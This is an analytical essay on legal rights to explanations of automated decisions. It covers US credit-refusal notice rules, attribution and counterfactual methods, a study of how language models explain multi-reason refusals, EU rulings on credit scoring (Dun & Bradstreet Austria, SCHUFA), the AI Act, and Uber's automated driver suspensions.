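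Regulation B sets no number of reasons. The figure of four comes from a remark in the commentary that disclosing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The CFPB cites no evidence there for four rather than three or six. The worry is presumably that a long list hides the reasons that mattered. Under a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit. Those factors explain the score, not the refusal, so disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons under ECOA.

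Four is therefore a guide to how many reasons are useful, not a limit. If a refusal had five principal reasons, the rule against leaving one out should prevail, though the commentary does not cover that case.

### Choosing reasons on a scorecard

Many lenders have long used scorecards, which are very simple rule-based programs. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each item in her record, adds them up and approves her if the total reaches a cutoff. Suppose a lender scores four items and approves anyone with at least 300 points. One of the items is credit use, the share of her available credit that an applicant has already borrowed, and a lower share earns more points. One applicant, Ms Reyes, scores 270, so the lender refuses her.

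| | Credit use | Length of history | Recent applications | Payment record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 120 | 90 | 60 | 130 | 400 |
| Ms Reyes | 60 | 40 | 50 | 120 | 270 |
| Average approved applicant | 80 | 85 | 55 | 125 | 345 |
| Her shortfall from the maximum | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| Her shortfall from the approved average | 20 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 75 |

The main reason for refusing her is credit use if the lender compares her record with the maximum, but the length of her credit history if it compares her record with that of the average approved applicant. The reason changes only because the baseline, the record used for comparison, changes. The scorecard, her points and the decision stay the same, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

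Both baselines have drawbacks. Even the average approved applicant falls 40 points short of the maximum on credit use, compared with 5 on each other item. A lender that measures from the maximum will therefore give credit use as the main reason to many people it refuses, including some whose credit use is no worse than that of people it approves. Measuring from the approved average avoids this, but that average includes applicants far above the cutoff, so this baseline overstates Ms Reyes's shortfall, which was 30 points, not 75.

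The commentary mentions neither baseline. It gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people whose total was at or slightly above the cutoff and the other comparing her with everyone who applied. These methods can also put different reasons first. Suppose that people who only just passed average 78, 48, 51 and 125 points on the four items, a total of 302. Ms Reyes is then 18 points short on credit use and 8 short on history. If all applicants average 65, 62, 50 and 118, she is 5 short on credit use and 22 short on history, so history comes first. The CFPB accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method, so both of the table's baselines would pass on these figures.

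On a four-item scorecard, the lender would probably list credit use and history as reasons whichever baseline it chose, and only their order would change. The order still matters to a borrower who takes the first reason as the most important and decides whether to pay down a card or wait a few years. On a scorecard with twenty items, changing the baseline can remove an item from the list.

### What the baseline does to consistency

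Two lenders with identical scorecards but different baselines could refuse Ms Reyes on the same day and give her different main reasons. A single lender could also give different reasons to two applicants with identical records if it recalculated its averages between their applications. A lender could even choose the baseline case by case to give whichever reason was less likely to provoke a complaint. The obvious safeguard is to fix the baseline in advance, use it for everyone, and record which version produced each notice.

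A harder problem remains even with a fixed baseline, because no single item on a scorecard decides the application. Suppose the lender tells Ms Reyes it refused her because of the length of her credit history, on which she scored 40. Another applicant also scores 40 on history but has the maximum on everything else. His total is 350, so the lender approves him, and his file records no exception because the lender made none. An auditor who computed the inconsistency rate of "short credit history" would count his approval as a decision against that reason, along with many others like it. The rate would be high even though the lender's computer had applied the same rule to everyone.

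The reason that governs every case is "total below 300". Its inconsistency rate is zero, but Regulation B forbids a lender to give it as the only reason. This rule is sensible, because Ms Reyes would learn from it only that she had failed. But it means that the reasons a lender must give are contributions to a total, and any one of them may not have been enough for a refusal.

An auditor can still check that applicants with the same scores on all four items got the same decision and the same reasons. Because the points are only added together, the lender should also have refused anyone who scored no higher than Ms Reyes on any item. If it approved someone with 55, 40, 50 and 110, it should explain the difference. The ordinary measure does work for what the commentary calls automatic denial, where one fact, such as a bankruptcy, is enough for refusal whatever else is in the record. The lender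 must disclose that specific fact, and an auditor can count the applicants with a bankruptcy who got a loan.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

On a scorecard, the points for credit use do not depend on any other item. In a trained model, the effect of credit use may depend on other items. High borrowing might matter little for someone with a twenty-year credit record but a great deal for someone with a short one. Such a model has no fixed points for each item to subtract from, so lenders that use one need a separate method for finding the reasons for a refusal.

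One family of methods uses Shapley values, a form of feature attribution that takes its name from Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the items in the applicant's record are the team, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's score for her and its score for a baseline applicant. The calculation starts from the baseline applicant and replaces his values with hers, one item at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what came before it, so the method repeats this in every possible order and takes the average:

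Shapley value of an item = average, over all orders, of (score after replacing the item − score just before)

Suppose a trained model also approves applicants at 300, and the baseline applicant and a refused applicant, Mr Lindqvist, differ in only two items.

| Items set to Mr Lindqvist's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 340 |
| Credit use only | 320 |
| Length of history only | 310 |
| Both | 250 |

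His credit use lowers his score by 20 points if the calculation replaces it first and by 60 if it replaces his history first, an average of 40. His history lowers the score by 30 or 70 points, an average of 50. The averages add up to 90, the whole gap between 340 and 250. History has the larger average, so it counts as the main reason.

On an ordinary scorecard the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the shortfall from the baseline. Ms Reyes loses 60, 50, 10 and 10 points against the maximum, and 20, 45, 5 and 5 against the approved average. Shapley values therefore depend on the choice of baseline just as the simpler method does. With twenty items there are also more than a million combinations to score, so software often estimates the values from a sample. Mixing two people's records can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit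 history, and the model's score for such a person means very little.

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision, and a program searches for a small change to the applicant's record that would have led the model to approve him. Either of two changes would be enough for Mr Lindqvist. He would score 310 with the baseline applicant's credit use and his own short history, or 320 with the longer history and his own credit use. He could pay off a card within months, but his history will take years to lengthen, so a program that takes effort into account will select the reduction in borrowing.

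The Shapley method therefore puts history first, and the counterfactual method puts credit use first. Neither ranking is wrong, because Shapley values divide the whole 90-point gap between him and the baseline, while counterfactuals cover only the 50 points he needs to reach the cutoff. Counterfactuals also depend on a choice, because someone has to decide what counts as a small change. Measured by points alone, gaining 30 on credit use is as small a change for Ms Reyes as gaining 30 on history, so a program could recommend either.

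The law does not clearly favor either method. The duty to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal seems closer to attribution, while the Senate's hope that borrowers would improve their records seems closer to counterfactuals. A lender could check an attribution by changing the item it intends to name and rerunning the model, as the county could have done with its eligibility program. In 2022 the CFPB noted that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

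Attributions can fail to show an applicant what to change. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or an income below its minimum, and an applicant has both. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, whichever fact the calculation adds first moves the result from 0 to 1 and the other then changes nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each fact gets one half. Now suppose a second lender refuses only people who have both. The first fact added changes nothing and the second moves the result from 0 to 1, so each again gets one half. The attributions are the same, but the applicant has to fix both problems to be approved by the first lender and only one to be approved by the second.

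### When two grounds each suffice for refusal

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often language models' explanations go wrong at this point. In one test case, a family applies for public housing. Its net assets exceed $100,000 and it owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars admission under federal rules. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. A family that acted on this explanation, reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

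Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it names would turn the refusal into an approval without changing what the person asks for. When a refusal has several independent reasons, naming just one gives recourse only if it shares a fact with each of the others. Assets and home ownership share no fact, so naming only one of them gives no recourse. This follows from the rules alone and doesn't depend on the model that writes the explanation.

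The study used seven rule systems, four that control access to computer systems and three that determine eligibility for American public benefits (food assistance, public housing and federal student aid). Because each system is a short program, Arunkumar could compute every reason for every refusal exactly. The test set held 420 cases, half with several reasons for refusal and half with one. Twenty language models received the rules, the request and the decision, and by default had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and the program checked whether changing them could help. Across all variations of the instructions, the models wrote 141,750 explanations. On a sample of 200, the automatic verdict on recourse matched one based on a person's reading 95% of the time.

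In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, knowing just one of them was not enough to avoid another refusal in at least 95% of cases. The exception was a set of access rules in which all the reasons involved the same fact about the user's role. The models were usually accurate, but 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for a multiple-reason refusal would have left the person with another refusal. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%.

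| Independent reasons for refusal | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

The table gives the share of explanations with recourse validity. The frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, do far better than the small models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 99% across all the cases with several reasons. A simple instruction to name every rule closed much of the gap for the small models. Asking them to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference, which is surprising because that is what the person would ask.

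These figures overstate the models' performance, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it names would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also asked three of the small models what would need to change, then applied the changes they recommended. Only 17% to 21% of their explanations led to an approval.

Checking whether an explanation is accurate does not show whether acting on it would help. When three language models were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark, and those marks poorly predicted which explanations would help. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, almost perfectly separated the explanations that would help from those that would not. A lender that has staff or software review its refusal letters should probably have them check both whether the reasons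 are correct and whether acting on them would work.

None of the seven systems decides on credit, and no applicants took part. Most of the eligibility refusals in the study have more than one reason, but that count gives every combination of facts equal weight, and real applicants' combinations are not equally likely. The paper therefore shows how explanations fail when a refusal has several reasons, but not how often a real benefits office or bank faces such cases. Arunkumar also cites a 2025 user study by Upadhyay and colleagues, which found that plain lists of reasons helped people as often as counterfactuals did when a refusal had a single reason.

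Arunkumar observes that a credit notice can follow the guidance on four reasons and still give no recourse when more than four grounds each suffice for refusal. A lender with only two or three such grounds, though, can name them all within the guidance. The order in which a lender checks its grounds seems more likely to cause trouble. Suppose a lender runs a scorecard first and has an employee examine the income of those who pass. Ms Reyes fails the scorecard. Under the commentary her reasons must come from the scorecard, and rightly, since nobody has looked at her income. She pays down her card, reapplies and passes the scorecard, but the employee refuses her because she earns too little. Both notices gave the lender's actual reasons, yet the first led her to take a step that could not get her the loan. The lender could run the later checks before refusing anyone, or it could add a sentence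 to the notice saying that it had not yet examined her income.

Some people cannot change the facts that count against them. For example, the public-housing rules permanently bar anyone with a lifetime duty to register as a sex offender, and they need to know that no repayment or paperwork will help. Arunkumar did not test whether the models' output makes this clear.

### The circulars on complex models and their withdrawal

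The CFPB issued two circulars on what these duties mean for lenders that use complex models. In May 2022 it said that lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use, and may not use a model so opaque that they cannot give accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The Arkansas officials who testified that nobody in their department could explain the home-care program would have struggled to meet that standard.

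Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one, and must instead change the form or write in the actual reason. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender treats the profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice might have to give the type of shop or its location. In a 2008 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit for behaviour that included using pawn shops and nightclubs.

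On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice covering 67 guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), a non-profit that publishes legal treatises, the notice rests on a general policy against issuing guidance and does not dispute the content of any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, adds in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

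The withdrawal of the two circulars did not change the duty. Circulars are policy statements that bind nobody outside the agency, and these two relied mostly on quotations from Regulation B and its commentary. The statute still requires specific reasons, the commentary still requires them to be the factors actually scored, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. State attorneys general and bank regulators can enforce consumer lending law alongside the CFPB, and applicants can sue. Lenders no longer have the circulars' worked examples, or an official statement that using an opaque model does not excuse them from the duty. A lender could now argue in court that the closest reason its software could find was good enough. The text of the regulation goes against that argument, but the lender's opponent can no longer cite the circulars as the regulator's current view.

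### Notice rules beyond credit from 2027

From 1 January 2027, two states will also require notices for automated decisions in other fields. Colorado's requirements come from SB 26-189 and draft implementing rules that officials have published. An earlier Colorado statute, SB 24-205 of 2024, covered adverse decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and lending. It would have required a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human reviewer where feasible. Legislators postponed it before it took effect.

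California's rules come from the state's privacy regulator, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until the same date to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. A business must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, on request, give a person information about the logic that produced the output in her case. This requirement is closer to the wording of the European Union's data-protection law, which also covers credit scores, than to Regulation B. A business could meet it by giving an explanation that doesn't include a ground for the decision that the person could contest.

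The rules also leave out decisions in which a person makes the final choice, if that person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. That is a reasonable description of effective human review, and a business that actually provides it has done more for the applicant than a notice would. But it is difficult to distinguish such review from that of an employee who approves whatever the system produces.

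The practical change for borrowers may be modest. California's privacy statute exempts personal information already governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that covers much of what banks hold about their customers. People who are refused a bank loan in California will usually still depend on Regulation B for the reasons, while job applicants rejected by a program there will have a new right to ask how it reached its result.

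## An Austrian credit score and the European right to an explanation

Since May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, people in the European Union have been able to ask how a program reached a decision about them. For nearly seven years it was unclear how much a company had to tell them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case was about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

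### The refused phone contract

A phone operator refused to give or extend a contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as too poor a risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how it had reached the result. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had.

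The company had told her a score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had to give her meaningful information or at least explain properly why it could not. That ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, turned down her application, saying the company had done enough. She sued again, and the Administrative Court of Vienna had to work out exactly what information the company had to give her.

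The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the personal data behind each factor in the score (her date of birth, address, sex and so on), the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have checked whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

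The court had good reason to want a check. The score the company sent CK rated her credit as very good, yet the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. If the company had explained a different calculation from the one the operator relied on, "equal weighting" could have accurately described a score that had nothing to do with the refusal.

### How a score became a decision

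The GDPR gives people subject to automated decision-making a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. In credit scoring, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the customer, so it was unclear whether the scoring company made a decision. The CJEU suspended CK's case until it had answered that question in a German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the credit agency involved.

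A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The Court held that the score itself was a decision. The word is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically. The German court had also found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant. A scoring company therefore makes an automated decision when its client "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

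The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be both obliged and able to give OQ the information she had a right to. The agency could withhold its method because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not disclose the method because it generally did not know it. The ruling also means that scoring companies now need a legal ground for decisions of this kind, because Article 22 prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

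How strongly a bank draws on a score is a question of fact, and the inconsistency rate can measure it. With "score below the bank's cut-off" as the reason, an auditor would count the applicants below it who got a loan anyway. The German court's finding implies a rate near zero. But the rate could also be low because people with low scores tend to fail the bank's own income check. An auditor should therefore look at low-scoring applicants who passed every other check. If the bank refused nearly all of them, the score decided their cases. The same score could thus be a decision when one client uses it and not when another does, and the scoring company may not know how each client uses it.

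### What the company has to explain

Once a credit score could count as an automated decision, the CJEU had to settle what "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant. It compared the different language versions, which are all equally binding. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest that the information is useful, the Romanian word suggests that it is relevant, and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both useful and easy to understand.

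The GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. The Court reasoned that she can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, so it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". Earlier readers of the GDPR had disputed that right because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble. Even if its system is complicated, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and accessible form, and she must be able to tell which of her data it used.

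The Court held that sending her the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. Suppose, for example, that a company rates a person from 0 to 100 on each of three factors and averages the ratings, and that its clients refuse anyone whose average is below 60.

| | Date of birth | Address | Sex | Average |
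|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 80 | 20 | 65 | 55 |
| With a somewhat better-rated address | 80 | 35 | 65 | 60 |
| If she were a man | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

"Equal weighting" correctly describes this formula but would not explain to the applicant why she failed. The formula alone would not explain it either, because it does not contain her ratings. Real scores may combine dozens of factors in more complicated ways than a simple average, so she might not understand the formula even with her own values filled in.

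The Court suggested, more practically, that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the last two rows of the table give two examples. Neither is much use to an applicant who only wants a phone, since she is unlikely to move house to get one. But the last row could help her considerably if she wanted to contest the refusal, because EU law forbids sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services.

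But the company would choose which row to send her. It could truthfully report the address and leave out her sex. The Court did not say how to choose among counterfactuals, and the credit models discussed earlier had the same problem when either of two changes would have brought approval. A company could reduce the risk by reporting the effect of each kind of data in turn, which for this score takes three lines.

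The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. If the Vienna court finds that the company calculated two results, she is entitled to see the profile that led to the refusal, and the company must explain why that profile differs from the favourable one. But the judgment doesn't give her everything on the expert's list. The Court noted with approval official guidelines under which a company need not disclose the full algorithm, and it did not hold that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. A short, plain account is easier to understand than a formula, but checking it requires the formula and other people's results.

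### Who weighs trade secrets

Under Austrian law, a person had, as a rule, no right of access to her data where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because access and secrecy must be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much of it the person affected may see, though under the GDPR the person should not be refused all information. Similarly, a judge in Idaho refused to let a publisher's copyright keep people from using their own scored assessments at hearings.

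This arrangement is useful because the authority can do what CK cannot. It could rerun the formula on her data, compare the result with the company's explanation, and look at other people scored in the same months to test whether the stated reason was faithful and consistently applied, all without publishing anyone's data. How well this works depends on the authority's diligence and technical staff. In OQ's case the Hesse authority rejected her complaint, and in CK's the city responsible for enforcing a final ruling decided there was nothing left to enforce. Both women could go to court, but more than five years passed between CK's final ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg, which sent the matter back to Vienna.

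Companies at least know about the duty. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about information rights in credit scoring.

### Three rights with different triggers

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers loans and other consumer credit, and national laws implementing it apply from 20 November 2026. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk and classes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

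| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
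| Who owes it | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be the scoring company | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What it covers | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision |

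Suppose a bank employee considers an agency's score together with an applicant's payslips and refuses the loan. If the score did not play a determining role, the GDPR right may not apply, but the directive's right does because the decision involved automated processing. The applicant can also ask the lender to review the decision. For loans, the directive therefore removes most of the dispute over how strongly the lender relied on the score.

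The directive would probably not have helped CK, because it excludes contracts for continuous services that the customer pays for in instalments as she receives them, which describes an ordinary phone contract. Article 86 of the AI Act may not have helped her either, because it binds the organisation that uses an AI system, and an operator that buys a finished score could argue that it uses none. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so neither a simple average nor the Arkansas home-care program would count as AI. CK's best claim would still be the one she made under the GDPR.

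Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Łukasz Górski, 2026) concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, where the directive applies instead. That may go too far, since "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 could still add whatever the directive leaves out. Of the three texts, Article 86 comes closest to requiring the grounds of the decision, and not only an account of the processing, with its phrase "main elements of the decision".

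It is also unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the duties of providers and users of stand-alone systems. Article 86 imposes a duty on users, so it might seem to have been postponed too.

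But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new fixed dates as applying to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, lists 2 August 2026 as the general start date for provisions that did not yet apply. On that reading, people already have the right. A bank would reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Relying on Article 86 alone is risky until a court or the European Commission settles the point.

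Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Joana Soares (2026) reported in April, before the final text, that the Act's rules do not apply to systems already on the market unless someone significantly modifies them, though systems used by public authorities have a 2030 deadline. A lender could therefore run an existing scoring model outside the Act for years, but the GDPR and the directive would still apply to it.

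### Whether an explanation must include a legal justification

Górski, of the University of Warsaw, thinks all of these rights will fail if companies can satisfy them with technical explanations. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but the customer gains nothing she can use. She may learn only that the company used AI, or receive formulas and weights that nobody connects to her situation.

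Some of his evidence comes from his own experiments with lawyers. The researchers showed them texts in which a program had marked the fragments most relevant to its classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts and chains of argument, did not know how to interpret the marked fragments. He also points out that overall weights can mislead, since a model may give income half the weight across all applicants even though one applicant was rejected because of her credit history. He cites rulings by courts in Amsterdam and Austria that companies need only disclose such overall weights.

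Like Hadfield, Górski distinguishes explanation from justification, using the philosophy of science terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification". A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should be held to the same standard. He wants the bank to set out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them.

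His textual argument rests partly on the directive's requirement to explain the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic, but a lender could describe those without showing that the processing was proper. The data protection guidelines he quotes are better support. Under them, companies should tell people why they consider each category of data pertinent, which calls for a justification. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority, which Górski credits with being the first to demand justifications, fined a bank 300,000 euros because it would not tell a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income why its program had refused him a credit card.

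Górski discusses SCHUFA but not the ruling in CK's case, which had already dealt with the practice he could most easily criticise, that of complying only formally by sending out a formula. Under that ruling, a formula no longer meets even the formal requirement. The Court also suggested giving a counterfactual, which is a technical explanation that a layperson can follow. Górski's own survey of methods includes one that an applicant could easily use, the advice that cancelling some credit cards would reverse a refusal.

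His central claim still holds. Suppose the applicant in the table learns that she would have passed with a better-rated address. She now knows exactly what happened, but not why the company thinks her address bears on whether she will pay a phone bill, or whether the law allows the company to use it this way. Feature attribution has the same limit. It could show her that her address lowered her score by 20 points, but whether 20 points was too many depends on a standard that is not in the model.

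In consumer credit, EU law supplies part of such a standard. The directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender that used date of birth, address and sex would struggle to justify itself under that rule. But a regulator could only detect their use through a reliable technical explanation of what went into the score.

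This is the best argument for keeping technical explanations, and CK's case illustrates it. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a neat account of her score, and the Vienna court suspected it was false. A legal justification could be false in the same way, and would be more persuasive. Górski accepts that technical explanations help engineers find errors and biases, and can reveal that a model discriminates by age. Yet he suggests that language models could one day write the justifications from the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to check them. He concedes that these texts may be only "seemingly convincing". The logical rules would not remove that danger, because they could accept a lawful reason that had not decided the case, as the checker for Californian food assistance could.

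Technical explanation methods are not yet good enough for this role either. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares what several areas of European law require of these methods. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that current methods fall short, especially in representing the model correctly. For now, a lender is safer with a model simple enough to read directly.

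### What public bodies already owe

Górski asks private lenders to accept a duty that public bodies in Europe have had for decades. The EU's treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration. The CJEU extended a similar duty to national authorities in 1987, in *UNECTEF v Heylens*. The French authorities had refused to recognise the diploma of a Belgian football trainer who worked for the club in Lille. The only reason they gave was a special committee's adverse opinion, which contained no reasons.

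The Court held that he was entitled to know the grounds, either in the decision or on request, so that he could decide whether it was worth going to court. The committee's opinion had much the same role as SCHUFA's score, because the authority that refused him relied on a conclusion that it could not or did not explain. A welfare office or visa service that adopts a program's output without giving reasons would repeat the French authorities' mistake, and the person refused could complain without relying on the GDPR.

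The duty to justify decisions fits private companies less well, since a phone operator, unlike a benefits office, has no statutory list of grounds and is mostly free to choose its customers. The law limits this freedom in some ways, such as by banning discrimination and restricting the types of information used for loans. The duty would be useful mainly where these limits apply, and the company would have to show that its reason was not a forbidden one.

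In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) propose requiring the justification earlier, by treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer has justified it. The developer would have to show a licensing agency that the system is accurate and fair, that it does not discriminate or manipulate people, and that its purpose and legal basis are legitimate. Hadfield's proposed licence is similar, but would depend on whether an organisation's managers can justify its decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale see the AI Act as a first step towards such a regime, and want it to cover more systems and make the justifications more public.

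Putting the burden on developers makes sense because they have the data and can still change the design. An agency could have asked Dun & Bradstreet why sex or address belonged in a credit score before anyone lost a phone contract over it, and CK would not have needed to bring the case alone. Individual errors would still occur under an approved scoring method. For example, the company could have sent CK the result of one calculation and her phone operator the result of another.

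## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

An error like the one in CK's case is found only if somebody reconsiders the case. Uber told judges in Amsterdam that its staff always did this before the company closed a driver's account for fraud. For three of the four drivers who sued, the appeal court found no evidence that the staff's review was much more than a formality.

### What drivers could find out

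Uber calls blocking a driver's account "deactivation". A blocked driver cannot get rides through the app. From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings, and blocked accounts automatically. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that a driver could lose access if the software flagged him as having taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepted trips he did not mean to complete. Blocks for suspected fraud were temporary. Low ratings also led to temporary blocks, and to permanent ones if the ratings stayed low.

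Permanently closing an account for fraud involved more steps, at least in the procedure Uber described in court. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a program called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of an operational risk team then examined the case, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Both had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

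The four drivers saw none of this. Uber told each of them by message that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details, and the fourth described what the driver had supposedly done. Since ERAF applied written rules, Uber could presumably have looked up which rule each driver had triggered.

Alexandru Iftimie had driven for Uber in Britain for seven years when he received warnings of "fraudulent activity". He rang driver support and could not get a clear answer. After the system flagged him a second time, his union helped him obtain his data from Uber, but he learned little from it about the reasons, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court* (2023).

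### The Amsterdam rulings

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU later applied to SCHUFA's credit scores. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French statute that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 likewise covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" if "solely" were read literally, so guidelines that European privacy regulators adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

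The first rulings conflicted. On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had made solely automated decisions about a group of drivers and ordered it to reinstate them. Butler (2021), in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*, reported that the drivers complained Uber had accused them based on mistaken information and had not shown them proper evidence.

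In March the same court found no automated decision in the case of the four drivers. Uber had described its risk team's work, and because the drivers had not contested the description, the court treated it as proven under Dutch civil procedure. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. But the drivers had seen only the messages, so they were badly placed to dispute what employees did in a Kraków office.

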